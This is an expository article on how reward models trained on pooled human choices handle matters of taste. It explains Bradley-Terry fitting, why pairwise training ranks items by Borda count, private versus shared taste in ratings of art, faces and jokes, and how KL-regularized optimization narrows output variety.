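# Reward Models for Matters of Taste: Average Ratings and Individual Preferences

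## How ratings of taste become a reward model

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a piece of content, such as a chatbot's answer or an image, according to how much people would like it. Developers train reward models on human judgments, then use the scores to train another model or to select among that model's outputs. The method spread with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train the first version of ChatGPT. It suits goals such as writing a funny joke, because nobody can write a test for whether a joke is funny the way a programmer can write one for whether a program sorts a list correctly.

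People disagree about jokes, and some of that disagreement lasts, but most reward models give each joke, story or picture a single score for everyone. Whether that is a mistake depends on how the score is produced and what the disagreement consists of.

Lambert's 2025 textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic pipeline in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the language model to score higher on the reward model.

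### Collecting the judgments

Raters are the people whose judgments serve as training data, and items are the things they judge. A rater can score one item at a time, for example from 1 ("very poor") to 5 ("excellent"). More often, the rater sees two items side by side and says which is better. Many rating forms also have the rater mark how much better it is, on a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early work on chatbots used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie.

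According to Lambert, developers usually discard most of this detail before training and keep only which of two items the rater preferred. They can also turn separate scores into pairs by matching the highest-scored answer to a question with a randomly chosen lower-scored one. Ordinary users supply the same kind of data when a chat application shows two answers and asks them to choose, or when an image generator such as Midjourney offers several pictures and records which one they pick.

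Choices are popular because people find it much easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good answer. But a choice gives only relative information, since a rater can prefer one joke to another even when both are terrible.

### Fitting the score

To get from wins and losses to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one item wins. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of items A and B, then

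P(A wins) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An item that leads by one point has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change them, and a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to another score.

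The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number instead of the next word. Its input is the user's request together with one candidate answer. During training it scores the winner and the loser of each recorded comparison, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to reduce the loss

−log P(the recorded winner wins)

Suppose the rater chose A. The loss is about 0.31 if the reward model scores A one point above B, and about 1.31 if it scores A one point below B. The larger loss leads to a larger adjustment. Over many thousands of comparisons, these adjustments bring the scores to the point where the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

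Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the rater's identity "hidden context" because it affects the choices but is not an input to the reward model. Developers pool the data anonymously and train a shared reward model, which gives each item the same score for every user. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted scores rank items by Borda count, a voting rule based on how often, on average, people prefer an item to the others.

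### Steering another model

The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-N sampling. A language model writes, say, sixteen captions for a cartoon, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The language model does not change. In rejection sampling, developers also train the language model on the top-scoring outputs so that it produces more like them.

Reinforcement learning works on the language model continuously. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm changes the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers rarely let it chase the score without restraint. They maximize

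average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A large β keeps the model close to where it began, and a small β gives the algorithm more freedom. The restraint is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and a model pushed too hard toward high scores ends up exploiting the stand-in's errors. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs. They still begin with the same winners and losers.

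Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring response, however small its lead. This matters for taste because if a pun scores slightly higher than a dark joke, every user who makes the same request gets the pun.

### When both answers are good

Lambert illustrates the difficulty with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from ChatGPT. Both fulfill the request. A reader may prefer one but cannot show that the other is wrong, as they could with a wrong answer to "Who is the president of the United States?" A question is a matter of taste when two answers can both be good and people still prefer different ones. Tastes also differ outside poetry. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives the example of explaining a technical concept, where some users want a concise definition and others a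 detailed explanation with examples.

It is harder to say how common such questions are in ordinary use, but there is some evidence from LMArena, a website where users put a request to two language models at once and vote on the answers. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) analyzed 10,794 of its comparisons, all from creative or everyday requests that did not call for technical accuracy. Users had a clear preference in 78.8% of these, and the rest were ties. Two outside annotators then looked at a random sample of 50 pairs and found both answers acceptable in over 92% of them.

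So users usually preferred one answer, even though an outsider would usually have accepted either. The 92% is a rough figure because it comes from only fifty pairs. Jia and colleagues had also already removed the comparisons in which the user voted that both answers were bad, which must raise the figure.

They also looked for a common standard behind the votes. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, propose general reasons why someone might prefer each answer in a pair, then used an algorithm to sort all the reasons into two groups by similarity of meaning. If users shared a standard, the reasons favoring winners might fall into one group and those favoring losers into the other. The match was essentially zero (0.001 on an index where 1 is a perfect match). Some users preferred length and detail, while others wanted brevity. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reasons were GPT-4o's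 guesses rather than the users' own, and an algorithm set to make two groups may split the reasons by subject.

Jia and colleagues tested seven existing reward models on held-out comparisons. The models picked the user's favorite between 60.0% and 68.7% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark that emphasizes correctness, the same models scored between 59.0% and 84.1%. Jia and colleagues conclude that people have no unified preference on subjective requests. That may be right, but careless or arbitrary voting would also lower accuracy. Each user voted only once on each pair, so the study did not test whether users would make the same choice again.

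### What a single rating contains

Psychologists have a standard way to state this problem. They treat a rating as a sum of five parts:

rating = overall mean + item effect + rater effect + rater-by-item interaction + error

The overall mean is the average of all ratings of all items. The item effect is how far an item's average rating across all raters is above or below the overall mean. The rater effect is how generously or harshly a person rates items in general. The interaction is how much more or less a particular person likes a particular item than the item and rater effects would predict. Error is the part of a rating that would not recur if the same person rated the same item again, such as the effect of a passing mood, a slip of the finger, or an arbitrary choice between 4 and 5.

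Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, treat the variation between items as shared taste and the variation in the interaction between rater and item as private taste. The rater effect is harder to interpret, because someone who gives high ratings to everything may enjoy everything more or may just use the top of the scale freely. For that reason, *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* (2024) counts only the interaction as private taste.

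In this invented example of how the parts add up, Ana and Ben rate a pun and a dark joke from 1 to 7. For simplicity, their ratings contain no error.

| Rater and item | Overall mean | Item effect | Rater effect | Interaction | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, pun | 4 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1 | 4 |
| Ana, dark joke | 4 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1 | 5 |
| Ben, pun | 4 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | 5 |
| Ben, dark joke | 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 2 |

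The pun averages 4.5 and the dark joke 3.5. Each average is exactly the overall mean plus the item effect, because Ana's generosity cancels Ben's harshness and their interactions cancel too. With real raters the cancellation is only approximate, but it improves as the number of raters grows, and random error also averages out. An average over many raters therefore keeps the overall mean and the item effect, and drops the raters' generosity or harshness, their interactions with the items, and the random error. Dropping the error is useful, but without the interaction the average ranks the pun first even for Ana, who prefers the dark joke.

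The rater effect does no harm here, since it cannot change anyone's preference. When Ana compares the two jokes, her generosity adds half a point to both and drops out of the difference, as does the overall mean:

Ana's preference for the pun = difference in item effects + difference in her interactions = 1 − 2 = −1

Pairwise choices also have a practical advantage over separate scores, because a joke cannot lose just because its rater is harsh. The difference in item effects is the same for everybody, so, leaving error aside, only the interaction can make one person prefer the pun and another the dark joke. Ben's difference is 1 + 2 = 3 points in favor of the pun.

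### Why raters have to answer twice

In real data, a researcher sees only the ratings, not the columns of that table, and can estimate the first three parts by averaging over all raters and items. For Ana and the dark joke, these add up to 4, and she gave it a 5. The extra point may reflect a lasting fondness for dark jokes or just a good mood, and we can't tell which from one rating. For this reason, *Enhancing generalizability theory with mixed‐effects models for heteroscedasticity in psychological measurement* (2026), which sets out the statistical theory behind the split, puts the interaction and all remaining variation into a single residual term when each person has answered each item only once. Adding more raters does not separate the two, because each new person's ratings also have an unexplained remainder.

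A second rating helps separate taste from error. If Ana gives the extra point again on another day, it reflects her taste rather than error. Over many people and items, the part of the remainder that repeats gives an estimate of the interaction. This is why Leder and colleagues had participants rate the same artworks and faces again after a week.

Researchers usually summarize such data with retest reliability, the correlation between the same people's answers on two occasions. It sets a rough ceiling on agreement between raters, since people whose own ratings vary are unlikely to agree closely with one another. A better measure of private taste is the gap between how well raters agree with themselves and how well they agree with each other, because a rater who follows the common view will also have high retest reliability. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (2018) reports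 both correlations for ratings of unfamiliar faces. For gender, the correlation was 0.87 within raters and 0.79 between them, which leaves little room for private standards. For how dominant a face looks, the figures were 0.62 and 0.37, a wider gap. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it, especially after a short interval, which would inflate retest reliability.

The data behind reward models has the same ambiguity. Suppose 70 of 100 raters choose the pun over the dark joke. The Bradley-Terry model fits a lead of about 0.85 points for the pun, whether each rater would pick the pun seven times in ten or 70 raters always prefer the pun and 30 always prefer the dark joke. The raters' tastes differ only in the second case, where always choosing the higher-scoring joke gives 30 people the one they like less. Lambert lists whether to treat disagreement between raters as noise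 or as signal among the field's open questions.

There are three main positions on how to handle disagreement among raters. Some favor keeping the shared reward model, arguing that it captures what people have in common and gives everyone a single standard that outsiders can check. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of possible scores for each item and so shows where raters are likely to disagree. Gârbacea argues for personal reward models, whose score for an item depends on who is judging it.

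## What is lost when raters are merged into one score

Suppose a language model can write a pun, a nonsense joke or a mild joke on some subject, and raters score each one from 1 to 10. Pun fans, who make up 55% of the raters, give the pun a 9 and the nonsense joke a 2. Nonsense fans, the other 45%, give the pun a 2 and the nonsense joke a 9. Both groups give the mild joke a 6. The ratings contain no error, though real senses of humor are surely less tidy than these invented numbers.

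The mean ratings are

pun = 0.55 × 9 + 0.45 × 2 = 5.85

nonsense joke = 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 9 = 5.15

mild joke = 0.55 × 6 + 0.45 × 6 = 6

A shared reward model that learned to predict these ratings would put the mild joke first, although it is nobody's favorite.

Developers more often collect choices than ratings. Pun fans choose the pun over either of the other jokes, and nonsense fans choose either of the others over the pun. The pun therefore wins 55% of its comparisons with each of the other jokes and ranks first. If users have the same tastes as the raters, 45% of them get a joke they rate 2.

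| How the joke is chosen | Joke | Pun fans' rating | Nonsense fans' rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean rating | Mild joke | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Pairwise choices | Pun | 9 | 2 | 5.85 |
| By person | Each person's favorite | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The two shared outcomes have almost the same average rating. The large loss, about three points, comes from giving everyone the same joke. That figure depends on the invented ratings. If everybody gave the mild joke an 8, the loss from sharing it would be only one point.

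### Why pairwise training ranks by Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry training ranks items by Borda count, which is an item's average win rate against the other items. The pun wins because its Borda count is 0.55, compared with 0.50 for the mild joke and 0.45 for the nonsense joke.

The proof uses the fact that training adjusts scores to reduce the loss. If the pun wins more often than its score predicts, training raises the score, and if it wins less often, training lowers it. The adjustments stop when each item's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual one. Items with higher scores always have higher predicted win rates, so the scores must rank the items in the same order as the Borda counts.

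The fitted scores are about 0.13 for the pun, 0 for the mild joke and −0.13 for the nonsense joke. These scores imply that the pun beats the mild joke 53% of the time and the nonsense joke 57% of the time. The true rate is 55% for both pairs, which is the average of the two estimates.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the mathematics to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. They also point out that the theorem is idealized, since it assumes unlimited comparisons and lets every item have its own score. A real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters. Under that constraint, a linear reward model can score one item below another even when every rater prefers the first.

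### A fourth joke changes the winner

Borda count depends on which other jokes are being compared. Suppose we add a dull joke that everybody rates 4 and nobody would pick. The pun still wins 55% of its comparisons with each rival, so its Borda count stays at 0.55. The mild joke beats the dull one every time, which raises its Borda count from 0.50 to 0.67 and moves it into first place.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a similar example with two equally common types of rater. One type values the first answer at 6 and the second at 1, and the other values them at 3 and 9. The second answer narrowly leads in both mean value and Borda count. Adding a third answer that both types value at 2 puts the first answer ahead in Borda count, at about 0.62 to 0.55, although neither type has changed how it values the first two.

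This complicates a common criticism of Borda count, that it favors bland items over distinctive ones. Halpern and colleagues describe it as a rule that rewards broad acceptability and marks down polarizing answers. That happens with four jokes, but with three the polarizing pun wins. A bland item does well when there are many weak candidates for it to beat. The candidates usually come from a language model, so the outcome depends partly on what that model writes, and even near-copies of one answer can shift the scores.

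Many developers also reduce each pair to its majority winner before training, according to Halpern and colleagues. A 55% win then counts the same as a unanimous one. Under this rule, the pun returns to first place even with the dull joke present, because most raters prefer it to each rival.

### When the ranking matches the average rating

Siththaranjan and colleagues also worked out when pairwise training ranks items by their mean utility, or how much people value them on average. Each person's opinion of an item can be written as the item's mean plus a personal deviation. The ranking follows the means if the deviations have the same distribution for every item and are independent from one item to the next, and if some raters are close enough to indifferent that a small difference in means can change their choice.

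The three jokes are far from meeting this condition. Nobody deviates from the mean on the mild joke, while opinions of the pun are either 3.15 points above its mean or 3.85 below it. The deviations are also linked, since anyone who loves the pun dislikes the nonsense joke. Real jokes probably don't meet the condition either, because some divide an audience much more than others. Even when the condition holds, it guarantees only the order of the scores, not the size of the gaps between them.

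Another of their results explains how the strength of people's feelings is lost. Borda count replaces each rating with its rank among that person's ratings. With three jokes, a person's favorite counts as 1, the next as 0.5 and the last as 0. Suppose the nonsense fans only mildly disliked the pun and gave it a 5 instead of a 2. Its mean would rise from 5.85 to 7.2, but its Borda count would stay at 0.55 because it would still be their last choice.

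When there are many items and most of a person's ratings bunch in the middle, raising an item from 5 to 6 moves it past many others, while raising it from 9 to 10 moves it past very few. A Borda count, which uses only each person's ranking, then gives strong likes and dislikes less weight than a mean would. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an extreme case in which 90% of people slightly prefer an answer that the other 10% find offensive. The offensive answer has a lower mean rating than the alternative but a higher Borda count.

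Discarding the strength of raters' preferences isn't always a fault. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Using ranks also stops a rater who gives only 1s and 10s from outweighing one who rates everything between 4 and 7.

However, Borda count gives raters a reason to lie. In the three-joke example, nonsense fans get the pun, which they rate 2. If they claimed to prefer the mild joke to the nonsense joke, the mild joke's Borda count would rise enough for it to win, and they rate that joke 6. Fewer than a quarter of them would have to do this. The data would then understate how many people like nonsense.

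### What anonymous choices cannot reveal

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank items correctly by mean utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. Their proof compares two populations in which everyone values item A at 0. In the first, half the people value item B at 3 and half at −1, so B has the higher mean. In the second, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so A has the higher mean. Half the people choose B in both populations, so any method must give the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for one of them.

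Choosing for each person separately takes less information, because it requires knowing only which joke someone likes best, not how strongly they like it. But even each person's favorite can be impossible to recover from anonymous data. If pun fans and nonsense fans each made up half of the raters in the three-joke example, every pair of jokes would split 50–50, and the reward model would give all three the same score. It would do the same if every rater were indifferent and tossed a coin.

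The difference shows up when each rater answers two questions and their answers are kept together. For example, every rater could choose between the pun and the mild joke, then between the nonsense joke and the mild joke.

| Answers to the two questions | Half pun fans, half nonsense fans | Everyone tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Pun, then mild joke | 50% | 25% |
| Mild joke, then nonsense joke | 50% | 25% |
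| Pun, then nonsense joke | 0% | 25% |
| Mild joke twice | 0% | 25% |

Each question taken alone still splits 50–50 in both columns. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to work out which types of rater exist and how common they are. Developers therefore need to keep a label that links each rater's answers, though it can be a random number instead of a name. Allowing ties also helps. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) distinguishes lasting differences between raters from indifference that a forced choice conceals.

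Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the single reward model as fitting a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's choices. They measure how badly this can serve real users by dividing the highest average utility any shared policy could achieve by the trained model's average utility. They call the worst case of this ratio distortion. It depends on how decisive raters are, meaning how reliably they choose the option they value more. When raters are highly decisive and each makes only one comparison, no method can keep distortion below roughly half the decisiveness parameter. They found that distortion can grow exponentially for RLHF with a limit on how far it may move from the starting model.

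Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reach a milder conclusion in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They analyzed RLHF with clipped rewards and traced the exponential growth in distortion to a mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the starting model tends to write. Without that mismatch, distortion grows only in proportion to decisiveness, which is about the best any method can do.

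That is good for average utility, but distortion compares a shared model only with the best shared model. In the three-joke example, the ratio is 6/5.85, or about 1.03. A ratio of 1 would mean giving everyone the mild joke, which is still three points short of what each person could have had.

### How optimization enlarges a small gap

Reinforcement learning can turn a slight lead in score into near-total dominance of the output. The usual objective, average reward minus β times the distance from the starting model, has a known best solution:

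output probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

If two outputs are equally likely at the start, the ratio of their final probabilities is exp(gap in reward / β). In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) calculate this ratio for a reward gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value. The higher-scoring output becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

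Here is the result for the three jokes with equal starting probabilities and mean ratings as the reward.

| β | Mild joke | Pun | Nonsense joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 38% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 67% | 32% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 5% | almost 0% |

At β = 0.05, a lead of 0.15 points on a ten-point scale gives the mild joke about 95% of the output. With the Bradley-Terry scores, the pun wins instead. It leads the mild joke by only 0.13, but at the same β it makes up about 93% of the output. The nonsense joke, the favorite of 45% of people, then appears less than once in 200 outputs.

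Equal scores don't create variety either, because the formula then leaves the relative frequencies unchanged. If the starting model wrote ten puns for every nonsense joke, the trained model would too. The evenly divided raters are an example, since their choices produce a three-way tie.

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety, often called mode collapse, can be the correct solution to the objective developers set, rather than a failure of training. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that maximizing average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the distance penalty only opposes that pressure.

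To restore variety, GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the reward so that every output above a quality threshold becomes equally likely. Applied to all three jokes, this would restore variety but not the lost enjoyment. Someone given one of the three at random would rate it (9 + 2 + 6)/3, or about 5.67, on average, which is lower than the 6 they would give the mild joke. Variety helps when people can see several jokes and pick one, or when the system knows something about who is asking.

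### Evidence that training narrows output

The formula describes a perfectly optimized model, and real training stops short of that. Still, several studies have found that models become less varied after training on preferences. In the cleanest comparison, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested one version of Llama 3 8B with and without direct preference optimization. The extra training made the errors of separate runs more alike. However, the task was forecasting, where answers are right or wrong, rather than a matter of taste.

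Evidence from open-ended writing is less direct. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarizes work by Liu in which imitating example answers preserved variety and direct preference optimization reduced it. After training, 40% to 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark each produced answers that all had essentially the same meaning. TruthfulQA tests factual accuracy, so some of that agreement may be welcome.

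The same paper describes a case in which preference training does not seem to be the cause. Hamilton and Mimno looked into why models keep writing stories about lighthouses and men named Elias, and traced the pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A model can pick up a habit like this by copying examples, without any merging of raters' tastes.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that the largest drop in variety comes at different stages for different model families. Narrowing is common but not inevitable, since some models in the paper's own experiments were more varied than the human data they were supposed to match.

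Raters may also narrow a model's output through a taste they share. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2025 finding by Zhang and others that annotators tend to favor text that a language model already considers likely, even between equally correct answers. If all raters slightly favor familiar text, that preference is part of the item effect, so it survives averaging. More data would not remove it, and optimization would enlarge it like any other gap in scores. Output would narrow this way even if raters had no individual tastes.

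Models often retain more variety than their answers show. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used requests whose answers should have been spread evenly over the options. The models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. Some researchers get around this by asking for the whole distribution of answers at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of requesting five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, then drawing one at random.

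These studies show that output often narrows, and the three-joke arithmetic gives one reason to expect this. None of them measures how much of the narrowing comes from merging people with different tastes.

### When the candidates are too alike

Narrow output also damages the next round of data. If a model writes four puns, a nonsense fan can only say which pun is least bad, and the data will contain no trace of a taste for nonsense. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested this problem on values such as religious tradition and personal autonomy. (This is a different Zhang from the one who studied familiar text.)

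Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot, with four possible answers to each. Of the three answers the researchers had prepared, two leaned toward opposite ends of a scale of values and one was balanced. The fourth was a Llama model's default answer. People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models, whose English answers leaned almost entirely toward secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people had scores within the models' range.

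Some of the variation among people must be due to chance. About 14 of each person's 20 requests concerned the two scales in the main analysis, and anyone picking at random over so few requests could end up some way from the middle. The peak near "balanced" could come from people who like balanced answers or from people who alternate between the extremes.

The training experiment that followed does not depend on how stable those people's values were, because Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o as an artificial rater that always favored one chosen value. They tested whether four training methods could learn that preference. The methods mostly failed when the candidate answers came from ordinary repeated sampling, even across 21 different models. The researchers then had a single model write all four candidates together, instructing it to "generate four responses that represent diverse values".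 Models fine-tuned on choices among these candidates beat the original model in about 70% to 90% of comparisons, up from roughly chance. Because the same artificial rater chose the training answers and judged the results, these win rates show that the preference became learnable but don't measure whether people would be happier with the answers.

Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one type of answer makes another of that type less likely. They used it to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of choices by people in the same five countries. The table compares it with two earlier datasets: HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, and PRISM, which was designed to capture differences between raters.

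| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Separate data for each rater | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per request | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 requests |

With many raters per request and many answers per rater, researchers can see how opinion on a request divides and look for a consistent pattern in each person's choices. Raters also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. A dataset for humor could copy this design, but the instruction to the model would have to ask for different kinds of jokes instead of different values.

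## The case for one shared score

A shared reward model does not require developers to collect dozens of comparisons from each of thousands of raters, which is expensive. They can pool choices from anybody, including people who answer one question and never come back. The finished model works for a new user from the first request and stores nothing about individual users' tastes. Outsiders can check it by examining one set of scores instead of one for every user.

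These advantages matter only if the shared score is a decent guide to what people like. There are two reasons to think it is. First, people agree about a great deal. Hardly anyone, for example, prefers a garbled joke to a well-told one. Second, single ratings contain so much error that a model fitted to one person's few ratings might learn little more than that person's mood when rating, whereas the average of many ratings is very stable. Psychologists have tested both claims, mostly with pictures.

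### The beholder index

In 2006 the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp introduced the beholder index, which measures how much of people's taste is private. It comes in two versions:

bi₁ = interaction / (interaction + item)

bi₂ = (interaction + rater) / (interaction + rater + item)

Each word stands for a variance, which measures how widely that part of the ratings spreads around its average. An index of 0 would mean that everyone has the same taste, and an index of 1 would mean that people have no taste in common. Neither version of the index includes error.

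The second version counts how generously a person rates overall as part of their taste. Specker, Forster and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Warm, lively, rough?* that the right value probably lies between the two. The first version suits a reward model better, because a person's overall generosity can't change which of two items they prefer.

Leder and colleagues had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 photographs of men's faces from 1 to 7, then do it again a week later. About half the women followed their own taste, and their ratings varied for these reasons:

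| Share of the variance | Abstract art | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Item effect (shared taste) | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Interaction (private taste) | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Rater effect | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Differences between sessions | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Error | 22.6% | 18.2% |
| **bi₁** | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| **bi₂** | 0.79 | 0.44 |

Leder and colleagues put the share of private taste at about 75% for abstract art and 40% for faces. They give no margins of error, because they knew of no suitable way to calculate them.

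An index of 0.74 sounds fatal for a shared score, but it is less damaging than it looks. Suppose that shared and private taste both follow bell curves. A perfect shared score then picks the item that a person lastingly prefers, out of two chosen at random, with probability

1/2 + arcsin(√(1 − bi₁)) / π

By this formula, the shared score is right about 67% of the time for the abstract art and 79% for the faces, where guessing would give 50%. Even when private taste outweighs shared taste by almost three to one, the shared score is still right about two times out of three. More data from other people won't reduce the remaining errors, because the formula already assumes that the shared score is perfect.

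The rest of the women had to ignore their own taste and rate each picture as other people would. Their average ratings correlated with those of the women who followed their own taste at 0.98 for faces but only 0.64 for abstract art. The women who rated for others evidently knew what other people find attractive in a face, but had a much vaguer idea of what they like in an abstract painting.

A developer who wants data on shared taste could give raters the same instruction. In this study, the instruction lowered bi₁ from 0.36 to 0.27 for faces and from 0.74 to 0.68 for art, so it helped less with art, where private taste was stronger.

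### Why a reliable average can hide disagreement

Researchers often report the agreement in a set of ratings as Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how reliable the raters' average is. An alpha near 1 means that another group of similar people would produce almost the same averages. For the abstract art, Leder and colleagues found a high alpha of 0.92, even though any two women's ratings correlated at only about 0.2.

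Both figures are correct. Private taste and error shrink in the average, because averaging divides their variance by the number of raters. For the art, the item variance was 0.46, and private taste and error together came to 2.00. With 47 raters, which is about half of the 95 women,

reliability of the average = 0.46 / (0.46 + 2.00/47) ≈ 0.92

The women's private tastes were strong, but they differed so much that they nearly canceled out. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* gives a more extreme example from Hönekopp, in which 80 raters produce an alpha of 0.90 even though they correlate with one another at just 0.10. A high alpha can therefore result from having many raters rather than from strong agreement among them.

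The same contrast appears in a much larger study. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* (Brielmann and Pelli, 2019), 757 people online each rated the beauty of 225 photographs from OASIS, a public collection of 900 pictures of animals, objects, people and scenes. The average ratings from two random halves of the group correlated at 0.976, while the ratings of any two individuals correlated at about 0.40 on average.

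The argument from reliability is sound, but only for average opinions. A developer can measure the average opinion of a photograph very precisely, and that average predicts the average opinion of the next thousand people much better than it predicts the opinion of any one of them.

Brielmann and Pelli had another 59 people rate 45 photographs twice to find out how much of the disagreement between people is stable. They attribute 19% of the variance in ratings to shared taste, 58% to private taste and 23% to inconsistency between a person's two ratings of the same photograph.

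These figures probably understate shared taste, because Brielmann and Pelli squared the correlations to get them. If two people's ratings have only the item effect in common, their correlation equals the item effect's share of the variance, once rater effects are set aside. The data from Leder and colleagues fit this. Without the rater and session effects, the item effect makes up 19% of the variance for abstract art, and the women's ratings correlated at 0.19 to 0.21.

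Without the squaring, the split for photographs is roughly 40% shared taste, 48% private taste and 12% error. Brielmann and Pelli also found that a photograph's average rating explained 36% of the variance in individual ratings, which supports this split. Private taste is still larger than shared taste, but only slightly, rather than three times as large. The private share may be even smaller, since people gave their second ratings soon after the first and could have remembered some of them.

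### Agreement depends on what people compare

In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, students rated 200 photographs of celebrities, half of whom they had never heard of. Ten students rated each trait, and each student rated all the photographs twice. The table gives the shared part of their judgments of the unfamiliar faces, which is 1 minus bi₁.

| Trait | Shared |
|---|---|
| Age | 82% |
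| Masculinity or femininity | 79% |
| Attractiveness | 69% |
| Trustworthiness | 59% |
| Dominance | 45% |
| Resemblance to the rater's own parent | 18% |

The researchers included the last trait as a check, because students with different parents have no reason to agree about it.

Results can be very different for other faces. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* (Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov, 2022) reports a study in which 99 people judged 120 faces with neutral expressions. About 60% of the reliable variance in their judgments was shared for masculinity and femininity, but less than 4% was shared for trustworthiness.

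The gap between 59% and 4% most likely comes from the choice of photographs. Some of the celebrities were smiling, and people tend to trust a smiling face, so the students had a shared cue for their ratings. Neutral faces lack that cue. The two studies also had different raters, so this explanation is not certain. But Hönekopp had already warned that similar items can make taste look more private than it is, and Leder and colleagues deliberately chose artworks and faces that ranged from unpopular to popular.

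How much people's choices between jokes depend on private taste varies with the set of jokes, so no single number can describe it. A shared score works best when the candidates differ widely in quality, as when a weak language model writes one good joke and fifteen bad ones. If a strong model writes sixteen competent jokes of different kinds, the item effects are closer together and more of the choices depend on private taste.

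Hiring experts may not produce more agreement. Specker and colleagues compared 50 art history students with 50 psychology students, who rated three abstract artworks, and the lines and colors in them, on 14 scales. The art history students knew far more about art, but this made no significant difference to how much they agreed. Both groups tended to agree on whether a whole artwork was warm or cold, heavy or light, and happy or sad, but they agreed especially little on whether they liked it. The study used only three artworks, but it suggests that people can see the same qualities in a picture and still differ over whether they like those qualities.

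### What crowds reward in jokes and stories

For text, the broadest evidence comes from CreativePreferences, a dataset of 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgments. Spangher, Huang and colleagues released it in October 2026 with the paper *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. It has 42 prediction tasks in seven fields, including humor, fiction, journalism and mathematics. The researchers collected decisions that people had already made, such as upvotes, prizes and acceptances by editors, rather than hiring raters.

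They treat a preference as the sum of four parts:

preference = what a program can check + what words can describe + what a model learns only from examples + noise and personal preference

Spangher and colleagues call the first three parts together shared preference, and estimate them with three models. The first model uses only simple programs, which measure things like length and paragraph structure. The second adds written criteria, such as how well a joke hides its twist, and a language model scores each text on each criterion. The third, which they call the full model, is a language model trained directly on the texts and their outcomes. Anything the full model cannot predict goes into the fourth part.

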